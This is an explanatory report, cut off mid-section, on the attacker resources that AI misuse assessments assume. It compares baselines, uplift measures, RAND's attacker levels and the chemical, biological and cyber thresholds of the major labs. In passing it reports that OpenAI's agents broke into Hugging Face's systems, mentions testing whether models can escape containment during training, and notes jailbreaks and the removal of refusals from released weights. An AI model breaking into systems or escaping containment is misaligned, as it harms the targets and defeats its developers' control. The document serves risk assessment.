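# How much attackers are assumed to have: resource assumptions in AI misuse assessments and capability thresholds

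## Actor profiles, uplift and capability thresholds

In a misuse assessment, assessors try to judge, usually before release, whether an AI system would help people cause serious harm, such as breaking into a power company's computers or making a biological weapon. AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers carry out these assessments, and the companies use the results to decide how strongly to safeguard a system. Every assessor has to assume something about the attacker, because an amateur with a free weekend and a state laboratory with a hundred staff would benefit very differently from the same system. The *actor profile* is the skill, staff, money, time and equipment that the assessor assumes the attacker has.

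An evaluator's choice of actor profile can change how much an AI model seems to help. Suppose an evaluator tests a model by setting lone beginners and funded teams of specialists the same long technical task. In this invented example, the model raises the completion rate from 1% to 5% among beginners and from 80% to 84% among specialist teams. An evaluator who tested only the specialists would know that some actors can do the task, and would probably conclude that the model hardly matters. One who tested only the beginners would report a fivefold improvement, in a group that still fails 95% of the time.

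*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* (Zhang, 2026) describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with only ordinary internet search. A month earlier, Anthropic had conceded that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The fourfold figure doesn't help resolve that uncertainty, because state programs don't staff their laboratories with novices, and their scientists would presumably have done well on the same tasks without AI.

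Some assessors make a *worst-case assumption*, which here means a well-resourced attacker, to avoid overlooking an attack that somebody could carry out. Others make a *typical-actor assumption* and match the profile to the people they think most likely to try, usually people with modest skill and money. Assessors can also model many kinds of attacker at once and add up the harm, but this requires many more numbers that nobody knows well.

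### Baseline and uplift

*Uplift* is the change in an attacker's results due to access to the AI system. The *baseline* is what the same attacker achieves without that system, using a stated set of other tools. *Absolute uplift* is the success rate with AI minus the baseline success rate, in percentage points. *Relative uplift* is the success rate with AI divided by the baseline rate. The beginners and the specialists above have the same absolute uplift, four points, but their relative uplifts are 5 and 1.05. A claim like "five times more likely to succeed" therefore means little without the baseline.

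Some published figures are ratios of odds, which are easy to misread as relative uplift. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded (a made-up figure), 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 34% with AI, which is a relative uplift of 3.4.

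Assessors must also choose what "without the system" means. The control group in the novice trial had internet search. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a baseline of attackers who make little or no use of AI. CSIS recommends comparing a model with the tools the actor already has, which for most people by 2026 include last year's AI models. These baselines can give very different estimates of uplift for the same system. A new model might add a lot to web search but almost nothing to its predecessor. If assessors only ever compare each model with its predecessor, a long run of releases could each look harmless while the total uplift over web search kept growing.

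Success rates are also only one part of the harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the *expected harm* from one kind of attack as

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the damage per success. They work out this product with AI and again without it, take the difference, and sum the differences over all the kinds of attack. An AI system can add harm here without improving anyone's success rate, simply because more people try or the same people try more often. The actor profile affects all three factors. Attackers with a state budget are few, but they succeed more often and can pick bigger targets.

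### Feasibility questions and uplift questions

Assessors often conflate feasibility (whether the attacker can carry out the attack at all) with uplift (how much the AI adds). Much of the disagreement about actor profiles comes from people answering different questions.

CSIS uses a ladder and a gate to distinguish feasibility from uplift. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. Its height represents how hard that point is to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get there: expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Even a beginner has a rung or two, and a state may have nearly all of them. AI supplies some of the missing rungs. The harm is feasible if the ladder, including the AI rungs, reaches the gate, and uplift is how many of the rungs came from AI.

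A model can teach someone a great deal without bringing them close to having a weapon. CSIS gives the example of a model that explains uranium enrichment to someone who has no centrifuges or fissile material. CSIS also describes a 2026 project in which researchers used AI to design genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 of them in the laboratory and recovered 16 that worked. The AI contributed to this result, but the project also needed expert researchers, specially tuned models, DNA synthesis and a lot of laboratory screening. A beginner with the same AI would have had the designs but no way to make or test them.

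Assuming a well-resourced attacker is cautious when assessing feasibility but may be incautious when assessing uplift. If a well-funded team of specialists fails at a task even with the AI's help, a beginner with the same AI almost certainly fails too, but a beginner's failure doesn't show that specialists would fail. A negative feasibility result therefore rules out more attackers when the assumed attacker is stronger. For uplift, the AI has little room to improve the results of specialists who already succeed most of the time, so an assessor who looks only at them may approve a system that greatly improves everyone else's chances.

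### Where the resources enter a test

Zhang breaks the actor profile into six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Separating technical sophistication from domain knowledge seems right, since a programmer who has never worked in a biology laboratory would need quite different help from a biologist who has never written code. Each attribute involves a practical decision about the test, whether or not the testers realise it.

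The choice of participants in an uplift trial determines how skilled attackers are assumed to be. A trial with undergraduates, for example, measures how much the AI helps undergraduates. How many people attackers are assumed to have depends on whether the trial tests participants alone or in teams, where one member can make up for what another lacks.

The most visible assumption about time is how many hours or weeks participants get. In automated tests, the number of attempts allowed reflects assumptions about both time and money. Evaluators often count a task as solved if any one of a fixed number of tries succeeds, and Zhang asks whether five tries or 100 better match what a given attacker could afford. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a task on each independent try, it has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in five tries and about an 87% chance in 100.

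The tools given to study participants represent the equipment attackers are assumed to have. The control group's tools matter as much as those of the group with AI, because they define the baseline. The AI model also counts as equipment. When a company publishes a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that hold its abilities, anyone with the know-how can retrain the model to drop its refusals. An assessor who assumes a skilled attacker should therefore test a version without refusals, while one who assumes a casual user might reasonably test the model as shipped.

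The last decision is the pass mark. The 4.7-fold result was for written protocols. CSIS compares it with a trial in which 153 people did laboratory work, and researchers found no significant effect of AI (models from mid-2025) on completing the full sequence of steps. Grading a written plan in effect assumes that the attacker has the practical skill, laboratory and supplies to carry it out. That is a large assumption to make about a novice, and it is easy to overlook because it is in the marking scheme rather than the description of the participants.

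The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, advises companies to state openly what tools, skills and resources they think an attack requires and how capable they think the attackers are. Zhang would go further and have assessors write down the whole attacker profile before they run the test, much as medical researchers register their analysis plan before a drug trial. The argument is that assessors who set the profile afterwards are tempted to choose one that suits the result.

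### Capability thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Companies publish these thresholds in safety frameworks as if-then commitments to restrict access, add monitoring, tighten security or hold back a release if testing indicates that a model has reached the threshold.

Besides capability thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum lists three other kinds that developers could tie safeguards to: compute thresholds, based on how much computation went into training; risk thresholds, based on the likelihood or severity of harm; and outcome thresholds, based on how far a model advances a specified scenario. Compute is the easiest to measure but the weakest indicator of danger. Risk is what matters most, but the Forum considers it hard to estimate reliably. Capability thresholds are a compromise between the two,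 and the Forum finds them the most common kind for cyber attacks.

A company can define a threshold by the model's capabilities alone, or by how much the model adds to what people could do without it. Anterola and colleagues found both kinds among cyber thresholds: OpenAI's depend only on capability, while Google DeepMind's depends on uplift compared with having no generative AI. They point out that the same model could cross OpenAI's lower threshold but not Google DeepMind's. If a threshold depends on uplift, someone has to decide whose uplift to measure and how much counts as "significant". The Forum concedes that developers currently use their judgement to decide how much is significant.

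### RAND's five levels of attacker

A set of actor profiles for cyber attacks already exists in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND on how AI companies can stop thieves from copying their models. The report sorts attacking operations into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions in full.

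| Level | Staff | Time | Budget for the operation | Existing infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
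| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

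Each row gives rough upper limits, and each level includes the capabilities of the levels below it. The budget grows a millionfold from the lowest level to the highest, and the staff grows a thousandfold. The budget column alone is misleading, though. An OC4 operation has $100,000 per person for a year's work, which is about a salary, so most of the group's strength must come from what is listed in the last column. RAND also notes that a state that has already built its tools spends far less on one more attack than the full cost of developing the capability.

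RAND deliberately simplified by putting every attacker on a single scale, and it acknowledges that this has limits. The scale has no natural place for a rich group with no skills or a brilliant individual with no money. The limits are visible in OC3, which groups ten-person criminal gangs with insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have much less money and expertise but can already reach sensitive systems. RAND put them together because defending against either takes a similar investment. That makes sense for planning defences, but it gives no reason to expect the gang and the researcher to gain equally from an AI assistant.

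RAND also asked experts to score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 attack methods is for attackers at each level. Each score describes a single operation, so if many groups at one level are likely to try, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the score suggests. Each score also describes whichever attacker at that level is best at the method, which adds a small worst-case assumption on top of the choice of level.

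RAND limited its report to attackers who steal, copy or imitate a model's weights, and left out people who misuse a model through ordinary access. The AI company is the victim in these attacks, and RAND uses the OC levels to work out how much security it needs. Murray and colleagues later adapted the levels to attackers who use AI against somebody else, in risk models of, for example, ransomware attacks by an OC3 group and the disruption of infrastructure by an OC4 group.

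Using RAND's levels as attacker profiles is reasonable for cyber attacks but not for biology, where a profile would have to cover laboratories and materials that RAND had no reason to describe. Even for cyber attacks, the levels have to be used with some care because RAND defined them by equivalence. An OC2 operation is one roughly comparable to what a single capable professional could do in several weeks. If an AI system lets an amateur work at that standard, the operation has arguably moved from OC1 to OC2, and an analyst who then compares it with other OC2 operations will find no uplift. To measure what the AI adds, the analyst has to assign the level based on what the attacker had before using the AI, and keep that level fixed.

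## Which actors the companies' thresholds name

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Most of these thresholds describe the attacker in a short phrase, such as "novice" actors, and the company's testers have to choose participants, budgets and pass marks that fit it.

The table below draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's labels for its two chemical and biological thresholds. Google DeepMind's CBRN category also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

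| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 (known weapons) | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | None stated | Significant help to make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic CB-2 (novel weapons) | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | The team can go from design to deployment without recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
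| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | A "novice": anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 | The novice becomes able to create a known threat |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody | None stated | The expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model does the laboratory work without human intervention |
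| OpenAI High, cyber | None | None | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | None | None | The model finds unknown flaws in secure systems, or attacks well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift level 1 | Low to medium resourced actors | No generative AI | Uplift in "reference scenarios" that adds expected harm at severe scale |
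| Google DeepMind cyber uplift level 1 | None | No generative AI | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |

OpenAI's definitions are the oldest of the three and may soon change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In July, some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the framework further. It discussed monitoring, alignment and containment during training but didn't mention changing the actors or the baselines. In late September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices.

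### What the phrases mean for a test

Anthropic's "basic technical backgrounds" and OpenAI's "novice" would lead to somewhat different tests. Anthropic's example is an undergraduate degree in any STEM subject, so a physics graduate who has never worked in a biology laboratory would qualify. OpenAI requires the background to be *relevant*, which suggests a biology or chemistry graduate. The biology graduate would probably do better than the physics graduate without AI, but might also get more out of the AI's answers, so it isn't obvious which would show more uplift.

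Neither company specifies the novice's budget, time or access to a laboratory. Anthropic's phrase "individuals or groups" covers both one graduate with a free weekend and six graduates with a year and a rented workshop. Of the six attributes in Zhang's attacker profile, the companies' wording clearly specifies only skill and knowledge.

The two companies also set different outcomes for the novice. For CB-1, Anthropic requires that the model "significantly help", which concerns uplift. OpenAI requires assistance that "enables" novices to create a known threat, which combines uplift with feasibility. If a model raised graduates' chance of success from 0.1% to 1% (invented figures), the tenfold improvement could well count as significant help, but it would be odd to say that the model had enabled people who still fail 99% of the time. But OpenAI's outcome ends when the novice has created the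 threat, while Anthropic's includes deploying it, so OpenAI's novice has less to do. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, OpenAI's framework doesn't discuss the details of its capability tests. The framework therefore doesn't show how OpenAI would score such a case.

Google DeepMind's phrase "low to medium resourced actors" describes resources but not skill, and the framework's glossary doesn't define it. An unemployed virologist and a wealthy dropout might both fit, although they would need very different help. The best clue is in a passage about security, where Google DeepMind argues that these actors are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of stealing a model at the level of RAND's OC3 groups. That suggests they are weaker, at least at hacking, than ten experienced professionals with $1 million.

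The "reference scenarios" presumably supply some of the detail that the thresholds leave out. Google DeepMind built its CBRN scenarios from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts' judgement, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. The report calls the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is so little historical data, but the company still uses them to decide which scenarios to prioritise. A scenario at least lets testers consider what that attacker would have in the lab, which they would have to guess if they had only the threshold.

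In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower CBRN threshold for harm that is "significant but not severe", keeping the same attackers and baseline. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the changes, describes the two levels as very similar apart from the severity of the harm. So a company can make its framework more sensitive by covering less severe harm, without changing its assumptions about the attacker. Anthropic separates its two levels mainly by who the attacker is and whether the weapon is new. OpenAI does much the same in biology, where the attacker is a novice at the High level and an expert at Critical.

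The assumed attacker also affects how much effort testers need to put into drawing out a model's abilities. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a rule about using 1% of a model's computing budget for this, and instead required its testers to match the efforts it expects from potential adversaries. A lone graduate might try a few dozen prompts, while a team with millions of dollars could build custom software around the model or, if it had stolen the weights, retrain it. Google DeepMind wants conservative evaluations because it makes the worst-case assumption that outsiders may put in significantly more effort than its own testers. Its framework's CBRN threshold, however, is about people with modest resources.

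Security measures also depend on the assumed attacker. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard (the level of protection it now applies to models that could help novices) so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of users getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably defeats a model's refusals) than through theft. A few employees who could steal the model would hardly change that number. For CB-2, where the attacker is a well-funded team, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's Security Level 4, but it doesn't promise to reach that level on its own.

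### The baseline year

OpenAI compares a novice who has its model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the baseline novice has search engines, textbooks and scientific databases, but no very useful chatbot. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline is having no generative AI, and it doesn't specify a date.

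The choice of baseline year can decide how much uplift an assessment finds. In a hypothetical example, 2% of graduates could complete a task with the tools of 2021, 4% with the best models of 2023, 8% with last year's models and 10% with the new one. The new model's relative uplift is then 5 against 2021, 2.5 against 2023 and 1.25 against last year, and its absolute uplift is eight, six and two percentage points respectively.

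The great advantage of a fixed year is that OpenAI's comparison still captures gains spread over many releases. However, the comparison measures how far AI has come since 2021 rather than what a new model adds to what is already available. Once one publicly available model has crossed the threshold, every comparable later model will cross it too, even if novices would be just as capable without that later model.

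OpenAI's 2021 baseline is also hard to reproduce in an experiment. A control group recruited in 2026 would search a web with five more years of scientific papers, and many search engines now answer questions with AI. Testers can tell participants not to use chatbots, but the resulting baseline would be closer to Google DeepMind's than to the world of 2021. If testers instead compare people using the new model and today's web with an estimate of what people could do in 2021, they credit the model with everything else that has improved since then.

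The baseline year probably matters less for specialists. Chatbots in 2023 could explain textbook biology to a beginner but offered little to someone with a recent doctorate. Moving the CB-2 baseline from 2023 back to 2021 would therefore probably change few results, whereas the same move for novices could change many. A baseline year would be most useful for CB-1, but Anthropic doesn't give one there.

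Google DeepMind in effect uses two baselines. It decides whether a model has reached a threshold by comparing it with a baseline of no generative AI, but when deciding whether to release the model, it also considers what other public models can do and how well their developers guard them. If a rival's model is as capable and has few safeguards, the company reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. That is correct for a single release, but several developers could each make the same argument about the others, which would hide the gradual build-up of risk that a fixed baseline is supposed to reveal.

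### How Anthropic's upper threshold changed

Anthropic has described the attacker in its upper threshold in three ways within about 14 months. In March 2025, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. It was still using that phrase in February 2026, when it couldn't confidently rule out such help from Claude Opus 4.6.

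Later that month Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and replaced the state programmes with "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Such a team needn't belong to a government. It has experts, some money and perhaps a laboratory, but may lack the legal cover or the decades of accumulated facilities that a state can provide. Testers can approximate such a team by hiring scientists, which they can't do with a national weapons programme. The main difficulty is that expert-backed teams already use software, contractors and published research to work faster, and almost any good research assistant would also help them do so.

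In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the safety report that comes with the model), Anthropic conceded that a literal reading of its wording missed the risk it had in mind. In May 2026 it replaced the wording to "better track the threat model of concern". The attacker is now a "well-resourced team", but the term alone doesn't show whether Anthropic assumes more resources than before or fewer, because "well-resourced" and "moderately resourced" are relative to the kind of attacker. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities, and adds that it means the sorts of teams that would be realistic in practice. Many state programmes that count as moderately resourced would have more than that.

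The larger change in May was to the outcome. The threshold previously depended on how much the model assists the team. Now the model must "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, so that the team can manage every stage, from design to dissemination, where it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must also be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record drawn from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, notes that Anthropic regards this as a clarification, not a substantive revision. That may well be true of what Anthropic always intended, but the threshold is different for someone who has only the text and a set of test results.

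In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. These statements are compatible because the threshold's current wording requires the team using the model to succeed from end to end. For example, a model might halve the time that a team of capable young scientists needs for nine of a project's ten stages, but the team might still fail at the tenth unless it recruited a particular kind of specialist. The model would have helped the team a great deal, but its inability to replace that specialist would be enough to keep it below the threshold.

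With the February wording, the same finding would have been much harder to reconcile with a negative result. A well-resourced attacker isn't quite the same as a moderately resourced team with experts, but if a model significantly helps the first, it would take some argument to show that it doesn't significantly help the second. There is a reasonable case for the narrower threshold, because otherwise any model that saves biologists time might cross it. The drawback is that CB-2 now excludes any help that falls short of replacing a world-leading specialist, even if it goes well beyond ordinary research assistance, so a model could make a capable team several times more likely to succeed without reaching the threshold.

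If a model did cross CB-2, Anthropic's own plan would require fairly modest changes. It would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers. Models that cross CB-1 already get ASL-3 protections. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's two thresholds, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, had probably crossed CB-1, partly because its information could save "even experts" substantial time. As evidence about people with undergraduate degrees this is indirect. What saves an expert a week may be of no use to a graduate who can't carry out the next step, so the conclusion also depends on how much of the help novices could actually use. (Anthropic has run uplift trials with both kinds of participant.)

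### Cyber thresholds that name no attacker

The table lists no actor for any of its three cyber thresholds. Anthropic has no cyber threshold; the four thresholds in its policy cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

OpenAI defines its Critical level by how difficult the target is and how little human help the model needs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) paraphrases it as the ability to find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems independently, or to plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. Leaving out the attacker makes some sense, since the skill of the person giving the order shouldn't matter much if the model can do the whole job.

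Money still matters under OpenAI's definition. A model that breaks into a well-protected system for $200 of computing time and one that needs $2 million would both meet it, but a teenager could afford only the first. The definition also doesn't specify how many attempts the model gets, or how much preparation counts as "little" human guidance. For example, an experienced hacker might spend a week setting up the tools that let the model run unattended.

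OpenAI has already had to apply this threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), it said it couldn't rule out the Critical level for its model Astra, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. It imposed stricter controls before it was sure. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. The label means that Astra can do certain things to well-protected targets, but it is not evidence of whether amateurs, criminal gangs or states have gained the most from the model, which would be useful to know when deciding who should have access.

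OpenAI's High level is less specific about who the attacker is. A model reaches it by removing existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, but those bottlenecks depend on the attacker. An amateur may be unable to find a usable vulnerability. A criminal group may have plenty of vulnerabilities but too few people to run its extortion negotiations. An intelligence agency could be limited by the risk of getting caught. A model could remove the amateur's bottleneck without removing the agency's, and the testers would have to decide whether that is enough to reach the High level.

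Google DeepMind's cyber threshold includes a baseline and states the outcome as expected harm. Expected harm covers everyone who might attack, so the company has less need to single out one actor. Calculating it, however, requires estimates of how many attackers of each kind there are and how much each would gain, and the threshold text contains none. The framework does not specify who would use a model to attack others, although its reasoning about security levels for cyber mentions that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that is good at hacking. Google DeepMind still recommends the same security level as for CBRN, because defenders could also automate their work and stricter security would slow innovation.

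An attacker profile would have covered the Hugging Face break-in badly, since the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI now treats its models as possible attackers during training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it describes isolating them from the live internet and having teams of its strongest models try to get out. A threshold that names no human actor can cover both an AI system that attacks on its own and one that follows a criminal's instructions. But the resources in the two cases are very different, because an agent inside a laboratory has whatever computing power and network access the developer gave it, while a criminal has to pay for computing power and get past the safeguards.

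A company could follow the Frontier Model Forum's advice to state its assumptions about attackers and still leave those assumptions out of its published threshold. Outsiders could then judge a test result only if the company also reported the targets, tools and number of attempts its testers had chosen.

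## How the assumed resources change the measured uplift

Even an AI system that helps every attacker equally will produce more uplift for some than for others, because a success rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%.

### Equal help for unequal attackers

"Equal help" needs a definition. It can't mean multiplying everyone's success rate by nine, because nine times 25% is 225%. Adding the same number of percentage points to everyone's rate goes wrong in a similar way near the top. Multiplying everyone's odds by the same number always gives a possible answer. If an attacker succeeds with probability p without the AI, and the AI multiplies the odds by k, the success rate with the AI is

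p′ = kp / (1 − p + kp)

The table applies k = 9 to three attackers. All the numbers are invented.

| Attacker | Success without AI | Success with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.1% | 0.9% | 8.9 | 0.8 points |
| Trained group | 25% | 75% | 3 | 50 points |
| Specialist team | 95% | 99.4% | 1.05 | 4.4 points |

The trained group, for instance, starts with odds of 25 to 75, or one third. Multiplying those odds by nine gives three, or 75 to 25.

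Dividing p′ by p gives the relative uplift, k / (1 + (k − 1)p). With equal help, it is greatest for the weakest attacker and falls as the baseline rises, from almost k for an attacker who hardly ever succeeds to 1 for one who always does.

Absolute uplift is close to zero when the baseline success rate is near 0% or 100%, and it peaks somewhere in between. The peak is easiest to find using *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds. Multiplying the odds by k adds ln k to every attacker's log-odds, which is about 2.2 for k = 9. A graph of success rate against log-odds is an S-shaped curve, steepest at 50%, where the log-odds are zero. A shift of ln k therefore raises the success rate most when it is centered on zero, running from −½ ln k to +½ ln k. Starting log-odds of −½ ln k correspond to a baseline of 1 / (1 + √k). For k = 9 this is 25%, the same as the trained group's baseline.

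A more helpful AI moves the peak towards weaker attackers. The largest gain is 17 points when k is 2, for an attacker who starts at 41%, and 82 points when k is 100, for an attacker who starts at 9%. The actor profile that shows the largest absolute gain with one generation of models could therefore fail to show it with the next.

Which attackers gain the most from the AI also depends on the task. Suppose a harder task divides everyone's odds of success by 57. The specialist team's baseline drops from 95% to 25%, the trained group's drops to about 0.6% and the beginner's is almost zero. The same AI now adds 50 percentage points for the specialists, 4.4 for the trained group and about 0.01 for the beginner. This is a good reason to test stronger attackers on harder tasks. It also fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds, which name novices for known weapons and experts for new ones.

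### Floor and ceiling effects

Uplift is small and hard to detect when almost everyone fails with or without the AI (a *floor effect*) or almost everyone succeeds either way (a *ceiling effect*). In a trial with 100 beginners in each arm, the expected number of successes is 0.1 without the AI and 0.9 with it, and there is a 41% chance that nobody in the AI arm succeeds.

The evaluator would need about 20 trained groups per arm to have the customary 80% chance of a statistically significant result, compared with more than 200 specialist teams or more than 1,000 beginners per arm. A small trial with beginners that finds no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that the AI doesn't help them. The evaluator can get more beginners to succeed by setting an easier task, such as writing a plan, but the trial then measures uplift on that task.

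Mixing beginners and specialists in one trial can hide the AI's effect almost completely. If each group makes up half the participants, the overall success rate rises from about 47.6% to 50.2%. The overall odds of success are multiplied by only 1.1, even though the AI multiplied every participant's odds by nine. CSIS recommends separate comparisons for novices, experts, organisations and states, which would avoid this problem as long as the people within each category are reasonably alike.

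Risk modellers sometimes leave out steps where a high baseline leaves AI little room to help. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break an attack into steps and ask experts how much AI would improve the chance of passing each one. A single risk model can take the experts up to a month of part-time work, so for cyber attacks the modellers skip any step with a baseline above 85%. Skipping one step has little effect on the estimate, because even a rise from 85% to 100% multiplies the overall chance of success by less than 1.18. But the omissions compound, and if an attack had four such steps, AI could nearly double the attacker's chance of success without any of that increase appearing in the estimate.

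### From success rates to successful attacks

To estimate how many more attacks would succeed, an assessor has to multiply each absolute uplift by the number of attackers willing to try. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 beginners, 20 trained groups and two specialist teams each make one attempt a year. The AI then adds about 7.9 successful attacks a year by beginners, 10 by trained groups and 0.09 by specialist teams.

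The ranking that puts trained groups first is fragile. With 1,300 willing beginners instead of 1,000, beginners would add 10.3 successes and move into first place. The same would happen with 1,000 beginners if their baseline were 0.13% instead of 0.1%. Nobody knows the number of willing attackers to within 30%, and a trial would need a vast number of participants to tell those two baselines apart. The specialists' last place is much more secure, but they could still matter most if their attacks did enough damage, which is why the expected-harm formula includes damage as well as frequency.

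The number of willing attackers may also depend on the AI. More people might try if success became likelier, an effect that Murray and colleagues concede they don't model. If the AI had drawn in the extra 300 beginners, all of their successes would count as added by the AI, and the beginners' total would be 10.6.

### Attacks with several stages

So far the attack has been a single event, but most serious attacks have several stages, and the attacker has to pass all of them. The chance of success is then a product:

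P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of passing that stage for an attacker who has passed all the earlier ones. Engineers call this an AND structure. In the invented example below, the attack has one knowledge stage and two hands-on stages. The AI multiplies everyone's odds at the knowledge stage by nine and does nothing for the hands-on stages.

| | Beginner | Skilled technician | Funded team |
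|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge stage, without AI | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Knowledge stage, with AI | 50% | 50% | 98.8% |
| Each hands-on stage | 10% | 90% | 70% |
| Whole attack, without AI | 0.1% | 8.1% | 44.1% |
| Whole attack, with AI | 0.5% | 40.5% | 48.4% |

The beginner's relative uplift is five, but the beginner still fails 99.5% of the time. Even if an AI guaranteed success at the knowledge stage, the beginner would succeed only 1% of the time, because the two hands-on stages would be no easier. The funded team already had nearly all the knowledge it needed, so its relative uplift is only 1.1.

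The technician has the same relative uplift as the beginner but gains 32 percentage points, far more than either of the others. This is because the technician has the resources that the AI can't supply and lacks those that it can. An assessor who ranks attackers on a single scale of resources, as RAND does, could easily test only the bottom and top of the scale and never consider someone like the technician.

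Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, all of which must succeed (an AND structure). Information is the main barrier at the planning stage, but later barriers are mostly physical or depend on *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill people acquire by doing the work. Most existing tests cover the planning stage and part of one other, so a large gain on them might hardly change the chance of completing an attack.

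This is reassuring only as long as AI can't help much with the later stages. Anterola and colleagues call that assumption time-limited, because biological design tools, laboratory automation and AI assistants that guide people through laboratory work in real time are lowering the barriers. None of the work they cite demonstrates a complete attack. But if the AI in the table also multiplied the odds by nine at both hands-on stages, the beginner would pass each of the three stages half the time, and their chance of completing the attack would rise from 0.1% to 12.5%. The funded team's chance would rise from 44% to 90%.

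The number of steps in an attack also affects who is likely to be behind it. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a series of steps, where an actor's chance of passing each step rises along an S-shaped curve with the actor's power. They assumed that weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones. In their model, a powerful actor is the likely perpetrator of an attack with many steps, but weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators as steps are removed. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest step mainly limits what actors can do.

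An example with invented numbers shows how the assumed resources change the measured uplift. Suppose 1,000 beginners each have a 10% chance of passing each stage of a four-stage attack, and two funded teams each have a 70% chance. The expected number of successes is 0.1 for the beginners and 0.48 for the teams. If AI lets everyone pass one of the stages, a beginner's chance of success is multiplied by ten and a team's by about 1.4. The expected number of successes becomes 1 for the beginners and 0.69 for the teams, so a successful attack is now more likely to come from a beginner.

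### Stages with more than one route

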